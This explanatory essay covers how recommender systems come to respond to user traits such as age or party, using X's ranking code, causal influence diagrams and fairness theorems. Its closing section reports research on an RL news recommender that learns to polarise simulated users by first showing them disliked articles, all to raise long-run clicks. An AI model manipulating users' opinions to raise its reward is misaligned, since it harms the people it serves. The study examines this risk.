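# Which user traits recommender systems learn to respond to, and how to detect them

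## What it means for a ranking system to respond to a user trait

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large stock and ranks them for one person. Recommenders choose the posts in a Facebook or X feed, the next video on YouTube or TikTok and the films on the Netflix home page. Most large recommenders train on engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. They use past actions to predict future ones and put the items with the highest predicted engagement at the top.

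People also differ in traits, which are lasting characteristics such as age, sex, political party or how easily they believe what they read. Feeds can differ between people with different traits even if no engineer ever wrote a rule about those traits. If a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old use the same app and their feeds look nothing alike, the system may be treating them differently by age, but you can't tell from the two feeds alone.

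### How an engagement-trained feed works

X is an unusually well documented case, because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version from the finished timeline back to its inputs. When a user opens the For You feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Filters drop duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each remaining post, and a weighted sum turns those probabilities into a score:

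score(user, post) = Σ weight(action) × P(action | user, post)

A few multipliers then adjust the score. With the default settings, a reply from outside the user's network keeps 0.5625 of its base score (0.75 for being a reply, times 0.75 for being out of network). The highest-scoring posts make up the feed, with advertisements and other modules between them. X (2026) described the same weighted sum, with negative weights for actions such as blocking, muting and reporting, when it released newer code in May 2026.

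Other platforms differ more in what they reward than in how they calculate rankings. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, YouTube ranks by expected watch time and Facebook by a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments.

X keeps its current weights to itself, but *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives some from the March 2023 release: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Now take a post about pension rules, with invented probabilities. Say the model gives both users a 4% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of retweeting it, but puts the chance of a reply at 2% for the 55-year-old and 0.2% for the 25-year-old. Counting only these three actions, the post scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.30 for the older user and 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.057 for the younger one. A gap of less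 than two percentage points in one prediction has become a fivefold gap in the score. The weights were the same for both users, so the difference came in through the predictions. (It can also come in earlier, through the choice of candidates.)

To make such a prediction, most systems look at how similar users reacted to similar posts. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on feeds, calls this actuarial reasoning, and it does resemble how an insurer prices a driver from the records of similar drivers. Systems can judge similarity by whom users follow, what they have done or demographic facts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, behaviour is by far the most important of these because there is so much of it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record on more than half a million videos. Demographic facts help most when a new account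 has no record yet.

Users then act on what they saw, the platform adds those actions to its data, and the retrained model ranks the next feed. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes this as a feedback loop that makes recommendations more and more concentrated. The loop also makes the system harder to study from outside, because earlier rankings have already influenced the 55-year-old's history by the time a researcher looks at it.

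### Three routes from a trait to a ranking

The simplest way for a system to respond to a trait is to receive it as an input. Both users entered a birth date when they signed up, and the model may use it. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016) describes a version of YouTube's recommender that took users' age and gender as direct inputs.

*The Effect of Gender-Aware Curation Algorithms on User Engagement*, by Zhang, Goh and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether an input such as gender matters once the system has a long record of behaviour. In October and November 2023, about 400,000 users of a large Asian short-video platform were randomly assigned to one of two ways of ranking the comments under a video. Both used engagement history, and only one also used the user's gender. With gender included, people spent 1.0% longer browsing comments. Women became 2.6% more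 likely to post a comment and men 3.5% less likely. Because assignment was random, the gender input must have changed what people saw, and it must have added information that their history did not provide. The effects are small, and they measure how users reacted, not how much the two rankings differed.

A system can also pick up a trait from a proxy, which is a signal or behaviour that tends to go with the trait and can stand in for it. (A signal is anything about an account that the system can see, such as a declared birth date, a display name or an IP address.) Some platforms use proxies on purpose. YouTube's *Kids & Teens* page explains that, for US accounts, a model estimates whether the user is over or under 18, whatever birthday the account gives. It uses information such as searches, the categories of video watched and the age of the account. If the estimate is under 18, YouTube changes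 the recommendations. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, by Aras, describes a step in X's May 2026 code that attaches a guess at the user's gender, with a confidence score, to the feed request. Aras could not tell from the published files whether or how the ranking uses the guess.

A platform can guess a user's trait wrongly. In *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues surveyed 1,523 people and found that X misclassified women and LGBTQ+ users disproportionately often. A feed that relies on the guess responds to the platform's label, which for misclassified users differs from their actual trait.

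A ranking system can also use a proxy for a trait without anyone intending it. Some years ago, Netflix users complained that the company seemed to match thumbnails to their race, with Black viewers seeing two minor Black characters on the picture for a film. Netflix replied that it does not ask for race. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, both can be true, because viewing history contains enough information to infer race approximately.

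The last way a trait can affect ranking is through the user's behavior. The 55-year-old is closer to retirement, so they reply to posts about pensions and get more of them. The system can do this without being given or inferring anyone's age, and a 25-year-old who replied to the same posts would get the same recommendations.

The line between a behavioural proxy and plain behaviour is blurry in practice. A system that shows more pension posts to someone who replies to them is following behaviour. If it also shows that person river cruises because other people who reply to pension posts like river cruises, it is close to treating them as a 55-year-old. The same formula produces both results. An outsider who changes only the birth date on an account can therefore test whether the date matters, but not whether the model infers age from the viewing history.

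The ranking may explain little of the difference between the two users' feeds. Perhaps the 55-year-old follows a local newspaper and thirty old classmates who post about politics, while the 25-year-old follows musicians. Their feeds would then differ even if they were chronological, listing posts from followed accounts with the newest first. The supply of posts available to each user was different before any model scored them.

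### Interventions, and what "respond to" means

Causal diagrams are one way to distinguish these possibilities. Each variable is a dot, and an arrow from one dot to another means that the first directly affects the second. For the two users, arrows would run from age to declared birth date and to behaviour, and from declared birth date and behaviour to the feed. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves every other mechanism unchanged, so the change affects only variables that can be reached from X by following the arrows. Selecting people who happen to be 55 is different, because they also differ from other users in their classmates, home towns and reasons for joining the app.

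*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines responding in terms of interventions. A ranking policy is the learned rule that turns what the system observes about a user into an ordered list. The policy responds to a variable if, in at least one situation, intervening on that variable while holding all background factors and chance events fixed changes what the policy recommends.

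Their example of a university that predicts applicants' grades shows that a system's inputs don't determine which traits it responds to. The predictor receives each applicant's gender and high school. In the imagined cohort, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects grades, while gender affects neither. An accurate predictor will then generally respond to race, which it never received, because changing an applicant's race would change their school and therefore the prediction. Responding to gender, which it did receive, would not make it more accurate. The same framework lets a researcher work out from a diagram whether an objective such as maximising clicks creates an incentive for a policy to respond to a trait.

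The definition is broad in two ways. First, it requires a response in only "at least one situation", so an average effect of zero does not rule one out. If declaring an older age brings more political posts to progressives and fewer to conservatives, the policy responds to declared age even when the two effects cancel. Second, it counts all three routes, so a feed that merely follows clicks still responds to age if changing a person's age to 55 would shift their interests and, through them, their clicks. By this definition, most engagement-trained feeds probably respond to most traits, so it is more useful to know which variable has to change for the feed to change.

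Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, make this precise for signals. They take a fixed rule π for how a user reacts to posts and ask what happens when the platform sees signal s₁ instead of s₀. Their illustration is one progressive user shown to the platform as 25 and as 55. With Y as some property of the feed, such as the share of political posts, the response to the signal is

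Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Comparing two real people gives a different quantity, E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀], in which both the signal and the behaviour differ.

In the running example, with invented numbers, political posts make up 30% of the 55-year-old's feed and 18% of the 25-year-old's, a gap of 12 points. A third account follows the same people and reacts in the same way as the 55-year-old but declares an age of 25, and 28% of its feed is political. Two points of the gap therefore come from the declared age, and the other ten come from behaviour and the choice of accounts to follow. Comparing the first two users' chronological feeds would give only a rough idea of how much of the difference existed before ranking, because a ranked feed also brings in posts from strangers. As Morosini and colleagues say of their own comparison, switching from one feed to the other changes the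 pool of posts as well as their order.

### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Much of the public worry about personalised feeds is about "filter bubbles". Eli Pariser, who coined the term, wrote in 2011 of "a unique universe of information for each of us". Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* points out that researchers have since defined the term in so many ways that their findings are no longer comparable. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) takes a measurable definition from Michiels and colleagues, in which a filter bubble is a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, caused by the choices of the parties involved in recommending.

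A narrower definition of a filter bubble is more useful for studying traits. It is a narrowing of what a user is shown toward what fits their inferred traits, caused by the ranking and not only by the user's choices. Both the narrowing and the ranking's role in causing it are required. A policy can respond strongly to age and still show everyone a variety of posts. If the 55-year-old gets pension posts and the 25-year-old gets concert posts, their feeds differ, but neither is necessarily narrow.

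*Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of formal definitions, describes an echo chamber as a neighbourhood of at least some minimum size that supplies most of the user's feed and in which every contact's beliefs are close to the user's own. Someone who follows only people who share their opinions and reads their posts in chronological order can therefore be in an echo chamber without a ranking model. The Reuters Institute's *The truth behind filter bubbles* makes a related distinction between personalisation that people choose for themselves and personalisation that someone else selects for them.

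Like-minded clusters can form online without a filtering algorithm or a preference for like-minded company. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025) adapted Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which mild individual reactions add up to divided neighbourhoods, and the simulated online communities drifted toward complete segregation under those conditions. A simulation cannot show how often this happens on real platforms, but the result does mean that finding conservatives and progressives in separate feeds is weak evidence that the ranking separated them.

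### Four kinds of evidence

A causal diagram is the easiest place to start. A researcher draws which variables affect which others and works out whether an optimal policy would respond to the trait. The answer holds for any system that fits the diagram, but the researcher has to draw the arrows correctly, and a trained model may be far from optimal.

Randomised test accounts give direct evidence about how a live platform responds to signals of a user trait. Researchers run accounts that behave alike, randomly assign each a birth date or display name, and compare the feeds. They need many accounts because even identical ones rarely get the same posts. Since a test account has only a declared age, the experiment tests the platform's response to that signal rather than to age itself.

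A researcher with access to a model's internals can check whether the model has encoded a trait that nobody supplied, and whether altering that encoding changes the ranking. Published code is a poor substitute for this access. Bekavac and Mayer could see from X's released code that the ranking model uses the paid verification status of a post's author, but not whether that status raises or lowers the score. They also found a label for each post's political leaning that no ranking step in the released code uses.

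Only real users' feeds contain real traits and real histories, but in those feeds age, habits, friends and the supply of posts all vary together. Researchers can randomise some factors, for instance by assigning some people a chronological feed. They can then measure what ranking does to the feeds of 25-year-olds and of 55-year-olds, but they still can't tell whether age, or something that comes with age, made the ranking treat the two groups differently.

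## A click-maximising feed drawn as a causal diagram

A feed small enough to solve by hand shows each user one post, and its only objective is a click. Each user has a trait T, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and could represent which of two parties they support. The feed chooses between two posts, one aimed at each group. Users click a post that matches their trait with probability 0.6 and one that doesn't with probability 0.2.

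The feed never receives T. It may receive the user's watch history H, which matches T with probability 0.9, and the phone model C, which matches T with probability 0.7. (The numbers are invented, and H and C err independently of each other.) If a policy picks the matching post with probability p, the expected number of clicks per post is

0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p

so the best policy is the one that guesses T as well as its inputs allow.

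| Inputs | Best policy | Expected clicks | Must it respond to T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either post, it makes no difference | 0.40 | No |
| C | The post that matches C | 0.48 | Yes |
| H | The post that matches H | 0.56 | Yes |
| H and C | The post that matches H | 0.56 | Yes |
| T | The post that matches T | 0.60 | Yes |

The policy that follows H responds to T even though T is not one of its inputs. Suppose an intervention switches a user's trait from 0 to 1 and leaves all chance events unchanged, including whether this user's history is misleading. The history switches too, and so does the post. Without H, the best policy follows the phone model and still responds to T, but it gets 0.08 fewer clicks per post. The response disappears only when the feed has neither input.

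When the feed has both inputs, H and C disagree for 34% of users. H is correct for 79% of those users, so the best policy always follows H, which makes C unnecessary.

### Nodes and arrows

Everitt and colleagues showed how to reach some of these conclusions from the arrows alone, without any probabilities. They use a causal influence diagram, which has three kinds of node. Chance nodes are facts that the policy does not choose, here T, H and C. The decision node is the post that the feed shows. The utility node is what the policy is supposed to maximise, here the click.

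Arrows into the decision node show what the policy can observe. The policy is the rule that sets the node's value, and the diagram initially leaves it unspecified. Choosing a policy turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model, in which a researcher can intervene on any variable.

Suppose the toy feed also receives each user's text size. People with poor eyesight choose larger text, but eyesight has nothing to do with party or with which of the two posts someone clicks. The arrows are then:

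- T → H → post
- T → C → post
- T → click ← post
- eyesight → text size → post

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. One optimal policy responding is not enough, because it may do so without improving the result. If text size were the only input, a policy could show post 0 to users with large text and post 1 to everyone else. It would get 0.40 clicks, the same as showing everyone post 0. That policy responds to eyesight but gains no clicks by doing so, so eyesight would have no response incentive.

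### Which inputs can be useful

An input can help only if it carries information about the click that the decision and the other inputs don't already provide. d-separation is the standard rule for checking whether any path between the input and the click carries such information. A path can follow arrows in either direction, and it carries information unless a variable on it blocks it.

In a chain, knowing the middle variable blocks the path. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a fitness app that recommends how much to eat. The app has a step count and a walking distance estimated from that count. The distance is correlated with physical activity, but it is useless to an app that already has the step count. Knowing the middle variable also blocks the path in a fork such as H ← T → C. Watch history and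 phone model are correlated because both depend on T, and the correlation disappears among users with the same T.

A collider, where two arrows meet, does the reverse. Observing it, or anything it affects, opens the path. For example, if a child sometimes borrows the phone, that also changes the watch history, so T → H ← borrowed. Borrowing is unrelated to the owner's party. But once the feed has the history, whether a child produced some of it affects how strongly that history indicates the owner's party.

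An input is a requisite observation if some open path connects it to the utility, given the decision and all the other inputs. (Only utility that the decision can influence counts.) The 2019 paper gives a procedure for checking this by hand:

1. Mark the decision and every input except the one under test.
2. Start at the utility node and walk backwards along the arrows, without passing through a marked node.
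3. At any unmarked node, you may turn and walk forwards.
4. If you reach a marked node while walking forwards, you may turn and walk backwards again.
5. The input is requisite if you can reach it.

The phone model is requisite because you can walk back from the click to T and then forwards to C. Text size is non-requisite because you can't reach it. After walking back to T, you can go forwards to H or C, but both are marked, and walking backwards from either only returns you to T. If the feed could tell when a child had borrowed the phone, that input would be requisite, because you could walk back from the click to T, forwards to H, and backwards from H to the borrowing.

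### The response incentive theorem

The next step is to delete the arrows that run from non-requisite inputs into the decision, which leaves the diagram's minimal reduction. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits a response incentive on a variable X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. A diagram "admits" a response incentive on X if at least one set of probabilities and causal mechanisms that fits the diagram produces that incentive.

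In the toy feed, only the arrow from text size to the post is removed. Eyesight then has no path to the post, so it cannot have a response incentive, whatever the probabilities are. T keeps its paths through H and C. Deleting H from the inputs still leaves the path through C, as the arithmetic in the table showed.

Soundness, one of the theorem's two halves, means that if no path survives, there is never a response incentive. Any optimal policy can be changed to ignore the non-requisite inputs by treating each as fixed, for example as if everyone used normal text. Given the other inputs and the chosen post, text size carries no information about the click, so the changed policy gets just as many clicks and is also optimal. It now responds only to requisite inputs, which an intervention on X can't affect, so at least one optimal policy does not respond to X.

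This argument would fail if two inputs were each redundant given the other, as duplicates are, but dropping both lost information. The proof rules this out using a property of d-separation. If the diagram separates each input from the utility given the other, it also separates the pair from the utility. Two noisy signals of the same trait, like H and C, both count as requisite because neither is separated from the utility given the other.

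Completeness means that if a path from X to the decision survives, some model that fits the diagram has a response incentive on X. The proof constructs such a model. In its simplest version, a fair coin S is 1 or −1, the policy chooses D from −1, 0 and 1, and the utility is S × D. The policy does not observe S, but it observes W = X × S, and X is normally 1. The only optimal policy is to copy W, which always gives a utility of 1. If an intervention sets X to 0, W is always 0 and carries no information about S. The resulting decisions are then independent of S, so the average of S × D is 0. The average was 1 before the intervention, so the decision must have changed in at least one situation.

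For diagrams with colliders, the proof adds more coins, and the policy observes only whether neighbouring coins agree. It has to multiply all its observations to recover the coin that determines the reward, and it still fails without W.

### What the diagram leaves open

The completeness proof needs this construction because an open path means only that an input can be correlated with the click, given everything else the policy knows. The input may still not change the best decision. In the phone model, C is requisite according to the diagram, but the best policy ignores it. When H points to post 1, a C that agrees raises the probability that H is right to 95%, and a C that disagrees lowers it to 79%. C therefore carries extra information about the click, but post 1 remains the best choice either way because both probabilities are well above half.

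Adding a third post to the feed, such as a cat video that every user clicks with probability 0.55, makes C matter without changing any arrows in the diagram. A policy that uses only H still shows the post that matches H, because its click probability is 0.56. A policy that uses both inputs gets more clicks by showing the cat video whenever H and C disagree, because the post that matches H would then have only a 0.52 chance of a click. Expected clicks rise to 0.571, and the policy now responds to the phone model.

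So the theorem can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. Carey (2024) states this in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* and adds that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram permits it.

### Wanting to know a trait and responding to it

A variable has value of information if adding it to the policy's inputs would raise the highest utility the policy can reach. This is different from whether the policy responds to the variable. In the toy feed, seeing T raises clicks per post by 0.04 for a policy that already has H, and by 0.20 for a policy with no other inputs. The diagram admits value of information for a variable exactly when the variable would be requisite if the diagram had an arrow from it to the decision.

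T has both value of information and a response incentive when the feed observes H. A variable can also have a response incentive without value of information, as race does in the university example from Everitt and colleagues, where a model predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race has a response incentive because the path from race through high school to the prediction remains. It has no value of information because adding race as an input would not improve a prediction that already uses high school.

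If the university withholds the high school from the model, the results swap. The model can no longer respond to race, since no path leads from race to the prediction. But adding race as an input would now improve the predictions, because race carries information about the withheld school. Gender has neither property in either version. It is an input to the original model, but it is non-requisite, so the reduction removes its arrow.

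When a short-video platform added gender to its comment ranking, people browsed comments for longer, even though the ranking already had their history. This gives some idea of what value of information looks like in practice.

Value of information also helps distinguish following a user's behaviour from using that behaviour as a proxy for a trait. In the toy feed, T affects clicks directly, and history is only evidence about T. Suppose instead that T shapes what people have watched, and this forms a habit that alone drives clicks (T → H → click). The best policy still follows H and responds to T, but T no longer has any value of information, because the feed already has all the information relevant to the click. Everitt and colleagues explain in the 2019 paper that value of information on something unobserved can mean that a system partly infers it from what it does observe.

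They apply this to a well-known case about admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted men at a higher rate than women, and the explanation was that women had applied to more competitive departments. Two hypothetical universities might both take an applicant's chosen department into account, one to fill each department with the right number of students and the other to tilt the balance between men and women. The path from gender through department to admission is the same in both cases, but only the second university has a use for knowing the applicant's gender.

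*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) suggests requiring both incentives before calling a decision problem unfair. Its example is a model that predicts recorded car accidents from marital status and home address. Race affects address, so the model has an incentive to respond to race, but knowing race would not help a model that already has the address. Age affects accidents, so the model would benefit from knowing it, but none of the model's inputs depend on age. No trait has both incentives, so the combined test does not classify the problem as unfair.

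Someone who pays more because of where they live may reasonably disagree. The test also depends heavily on how coarse the inputs are. If an address captures only part of how race affects recorded accidents, race does have value of information. Real watch histories are also coarse, and probably none captures everything about a person's age or politics that affects their clicks. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe a formal understanding of proxies as an open question.

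### Counterfactual fairness

Response incentives also have a close connection to a definition from research on fair algorithms. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a trait A if changing the trait would not change how likely each decision is for a person:

Pr(D_a′ = d | inputs, a) = Pr(D = d | inputs, a)

Here a is the person's actual trait, "inputs" is the actual data the policy received about them, and D_a′ is the decision they would have got if their trait had been a′. The condition has to hold for every decision, every possible set of inputs and every pair of trait values.

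Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a trait if and only if the trait has a response incentive. Fairness depends on the probabilities of a policy's decisions, while responding depends on the decision in a single situation, so a policy that picks at random could respond to the trait in individual cases and still be fair on average. The proof replaces such a policy with one that goes through the options in a fixed order and always picks the first one the random policy might have picked. The replacement is just as good and does not respond to the trait. So if a fair optimal policy exists, there is no response incentive.

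This goes further than the older graphical test, which only rules out unfairness when the trait has no directed path to the decision. In the university example, both gender and race have such a path, so a badly designed model could be unfair on either. But optimising for accuracy creates an incentive for unfairness only on race.

The theorem implies that, in the toy feed, no optimal policy with access to H is counterfactually fair with respect to party. Removing H and C makes the policy fair but lowers clicks from 0.56 to 0.40. Some would say this standard is too strict for a feed, since under it any policy is unfair if it gives people more of what they like and their trait influenced what they like. Carey and colleagues mention a similar objection and a refined definition in which only some paths from the trait count as unfair, though someone then has to decide which paths those are.

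### Predictions that depend on a trait more than the data do

A policy can also make groups look more different than they are. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, measure this by comparing two gaps. Let Y be the true outcome in the training data, the label, and Ŷ the model's prediction of it. The gap in any quantity V between two groups is

ATV(V) = E(V | A = a₁) − E(V | A = a₀)

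and the introduced total variation is |ATV(Ŷ)| − |ATV(Y)|. When it is positive, the model has added a disparity that was not in the labels.

Their first example is a hiring test. Among male applicants, 80% have a maths degree and 20% a statistics degree, and among female applicants the percentages are reversed. Mathematicians pass the test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. A model that predicts the probability of passing gives 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and the gap between men and women stays at 0.012. But a model that must predict pass or fail, and is scored on accuracy, predicts a pass for every mathematician and a fail for every statistician, which widens the gap to 0.6.

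A feed first predicts click probabilities and then picks the post with the highest one. In the toy feed with H as its input, users with T = 1 click post 1 with probability 0.6 and users with T = 0 with probability 0.2, a gap of 40 points. The feed predicts 0.56 or 0.24 for post 1, depending on the user's history. Averaged over each group, these predictions differ by about 26 points, less than the true gap, because history is an imperfect guide to T. The feed then shows post 1 to 90% of users with T = 1 and 10% of users with T = 0, a gap of 80 points. The widening comes entirely from choosing the top post. If users clicked matching posts with probability 0.51 and other posts with probability 0.49, the gap in what the feed shows would still be 80 points, even though the click probabilities differ by only two. The gap would be smaller in a feed that shows many posts in order, since users can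 still see lower-ranked posts.

Disparity can appear even when a model only predicts probabilities and the labels do not differ between groups. In the second example from Ashurst and colleagues, a model uses an initial test to predict who will pass the final test of a music course. Men and women have the same aptitude and the same final pass rate, but the initial test is biased because all men with high aptitude pass it and only 90% of women with high aptitude do. Without knowing gender, the model can't distinguish a woman with high aptitude who failed the initial test from a student with low aptitude. It gives everyone who failed a score of 0.1, so women's average prediction is 0.04 below men's.

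Giving the model the applicant's gender removes that gap. A woman who failed the initial test now gets 0.14, although the score for a woman who passed drops slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903. It has been proved that, for models trained to output expected values, supplying the trait always removes the incentive to introduce this kind of disparity. This contradicts the common idea that a system is fairer without access to the trait.

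But a feed can still respond to a trait when it is given that trait directly. If the toy feed receives T, its predicted click rates differ between groups by 40 points, which is exactly the true difference, so the predictions add no difference of their own. The feed then shows post 1 to everyone in one group and no one in the other, so the gap between the shares of each group that see it grows from 80 points to 100.

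The diagram again shows only whether an introduced disparity is possible, which depends on some requisite input being statistically connected to the trait. To see how often such a disparity occurs, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met this condition. In 20% of them, the best yes-or-no predictor introduced a gap of more than 0.01. In another 1,000 models, which met the stricter condition for predictors that output expected values, the figure was 16%. These percentages come from random models rather than real platforms, so they show mainly that the effect is neither rare nor automatic.

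### Where the method can go wrong

The researcher has to know which way the arrows point. The toy feed assumed that T affects the phone model, but perhaps income affects both party and phone instead. The correlation between T and C could be exactly the same, and a feed with only C would still follow C and earn 0.48 clicks. The two parties would still get different feeds. But changing someone's party would not change their phone, so the policy would respond to income and not to T. Everitt and colleagues show with a similar pair of diagrams that reversing one arrow can remove a response incentive without changing any observable probability. Logged data from the feed therefore can't establish whether the policy responds to T, however much of it the researcher has.

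Designers know some of the arrows for certain because they chose the inputs and the objective, but outsiders often don't. A diagram with clicks as the only utility would also be wrong if the platform rewarded anything else. For example, if the feed earned extra money by showing advertisements for reading glasses, text size would become requisite, and eyesight could have a response incentive.

The diagrams also don't show how strongly the variables are related. A history that matches T 51% of the time gives the same diagram as one that matches it 90% of the time. The best policy follows the history in both cases, but the gap between the groups' feeds is 2 percentage points with the weak history and 80 with the strong one.

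Knowing all the probabilities is not always enough to work out how many people are affected. Suppose 10% of users have histories that always point to the wrong party and everyone else's point to the right one. Switching T would then change the post for every user. Or suppose 80% have histories that track T, while the other 20% have histories that don't depend on it and match half the time by luck. H still matches T 90% of the time, but switching T would change the post for only 80% of users. An experiment that assigned T at random would find the same 80-point gap in both populations. We couldn't use that result to distinguish the two, because nobody can observe the same person with both values of T. Carey raises this as a general problem for measuring how strong an incentive is.

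Another simplification is that the feed makes only one decision, while real feeds make thousands for each user and learn from the results. In the diagram, the toy feed with no inputs can't respond to T. If it shows a second post, though, it can respond to T using only its record of whether the user clicked the first. Suppose it shows post 1 first. A click makes T = 1 more likely, and no click makes T = 0 more likely. Guessing T from that one observation is right 70% of the time, so the second post gets 0.48 clicks on average, the same as if the feed had used the user's phone model.

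Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to handle repeated decisions. The first treats every decision but one as fixed. The second treats the whole policy as a single decision, so it no longer shows which recommendation an incentive belongs to. Carey proves that the first approach is safe for ruling out response incentives. If the criterion finds none at a decision after the others have become chance nodes, that decision has none under any policy for the others. The diagram must include the click log. Over many decisions, a policy might also gain by changing T itself, which is a separate kind of incentive.

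The last assumption is that the policy is optimal, and trained policies often aren't. Ashurst and colleagues warn that a model may be far from optimal if it is too simple or has too little training data. Too little data could produce a response that the theorem rules out. Suppose we train the toy feed on watch history and text size, and divide users into four groups, one for each combination of history and normal or large text. Within each group, the training log has five users who saw post 0 and five who saw post 1. The learner picks whichever post got more clicks in that group and tosses a coin if they tie.

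Users whose history points to post 1 have true click rates of 0.56 for post 1 and 0.24 for post 0, regardless of text size. But with only five users per post, two large-text users can easily click post 0 while only one clicks post 1. The learner then shows post 0 to users with large text and post 1 to users with normal text. It picks the wrong post in any one group about 15% of the time, and the chance that it treats large and normal text differently for at least one of the two histories is about 45%. When that happens, the policy responds to text size, and therefore to eyesight, even though the diagram rules out an incentive for either.

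With 50 users per post in each group, the chance drops well below 1%. Large platforms have far more data overall, but it is spread over an enormous number of posts and kinds of user. X drops posts from the For You feed after 48 hours, so each post has a short record, although models can also use data from similar posts. A researcher who finds a feed responding to a variable that the diagram ruled out therefore has at least two explanations to check: the diagram may be missing an arrow, or the policy may have learned from noise.

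## Policies trained on simulated users

Researchers can observe the same simulated user with different traits, which they can't do with a real person. They specify the user's trait themselves, as a number or a line of text, so they can change it, rerun the same trained policy and see whether its output changes. They can also follow a policy through many recommendations to one user. Unlike a feed that shows a single post, a policy that acts over many steps can have an incentive to change the user.

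### Incentives to change a user

A response incentive is about a variable's influence on the decision, while an instrumental control incentive is about the decision's influence on a variable. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if it contains a directed path

decision → X → utility

so that the policy can affect X, and X affects what the policy is supposed to maximise. Their exact definition isolates the part of a decision's effect that passes through X. Let U be the utility under the policy's actual decision, and let U_{X_d} be the utility if X alone behaved as though the decision had been d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in a given situation if, for every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

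E[U_{X_d} | inputs] ≠ E[U | inputs]

Suppose the toy feed from the previous section shows each user two posts, and the first can shift the user's politics. Arrows can't loop back, so the diagram needs one variable for opinions before the first post and another for opinions after it:

- original opinion → watch history → first post
- first post → later opinion → click on the second post

The original opinion can have a response incentive but no instrumental control incentive, because no post can change what a user thought before seeing it. The later opinion can have an instrumental control incentive, but the first post can't depend on an opinion that doesn't exist yet. A policy may respond to the original opinion in order to change the later one. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that shows posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users' clicks are easier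 to predict.

Side effects don't count as instrumental control incentives. If long sessions damaged users' eyesight but eyesight had no effect on clicks, the feed would have no such incentive on eyesight, even if every optimal policy damaged it.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, applied this analysis to news feeds that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of decisions. Such a feed usually records recent recommendations and clicks, but not why the user clicked. In their example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system has identical records for them, yet Alice is more likely than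 Bob to click on an article about national politics next.

Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore added users' opinions to the diagram as a variable the system never observes. Each recommendation can affect later opinions, which affect later clicks and so the reward. The system can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as a recommender manipulating users' opinions to increase long-run engagement. Tampering is "learnable" if the recommender could raise its expected reward by changing opinions. A trained policy "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

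The simulation has five users, and each session has 30 recommendations to one of them. At every step the recommender picks an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and a click earns a reward of 1. A user's opinions are represented by three click probabilities, one for each kind of article. The "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds. The other users are a moderate left-wing user, a centrist, and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones. The recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked.

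Showing simulated left-wing users a right-wing article makes them more left-wing. The simulator multiplies their probability of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the probability at 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

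Under this rule, a recommender can get more clicks by first showing people articles they dislike. For example, the strong left user clicks on an average of 12 out of 30 left-wing articles. With an invented factor of exactly 1.1, showing seven right-wing articles first gets only 0.7 clicks from them, but raises the probability of a click on each left-wing article to its maximum of 0.75. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. A recommender that maximized only the next click would never do this, because the first right-wing article loses 0.3 clicks. It adds 0.04 to the probability of a click on each later left-wing article, so it takes eight of those to make up the loss.

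Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. They chose a version without a neural network because it provably converges on the best policy. A neural version might have settled on a harmless policy only because it failed to find a more rewarding one.

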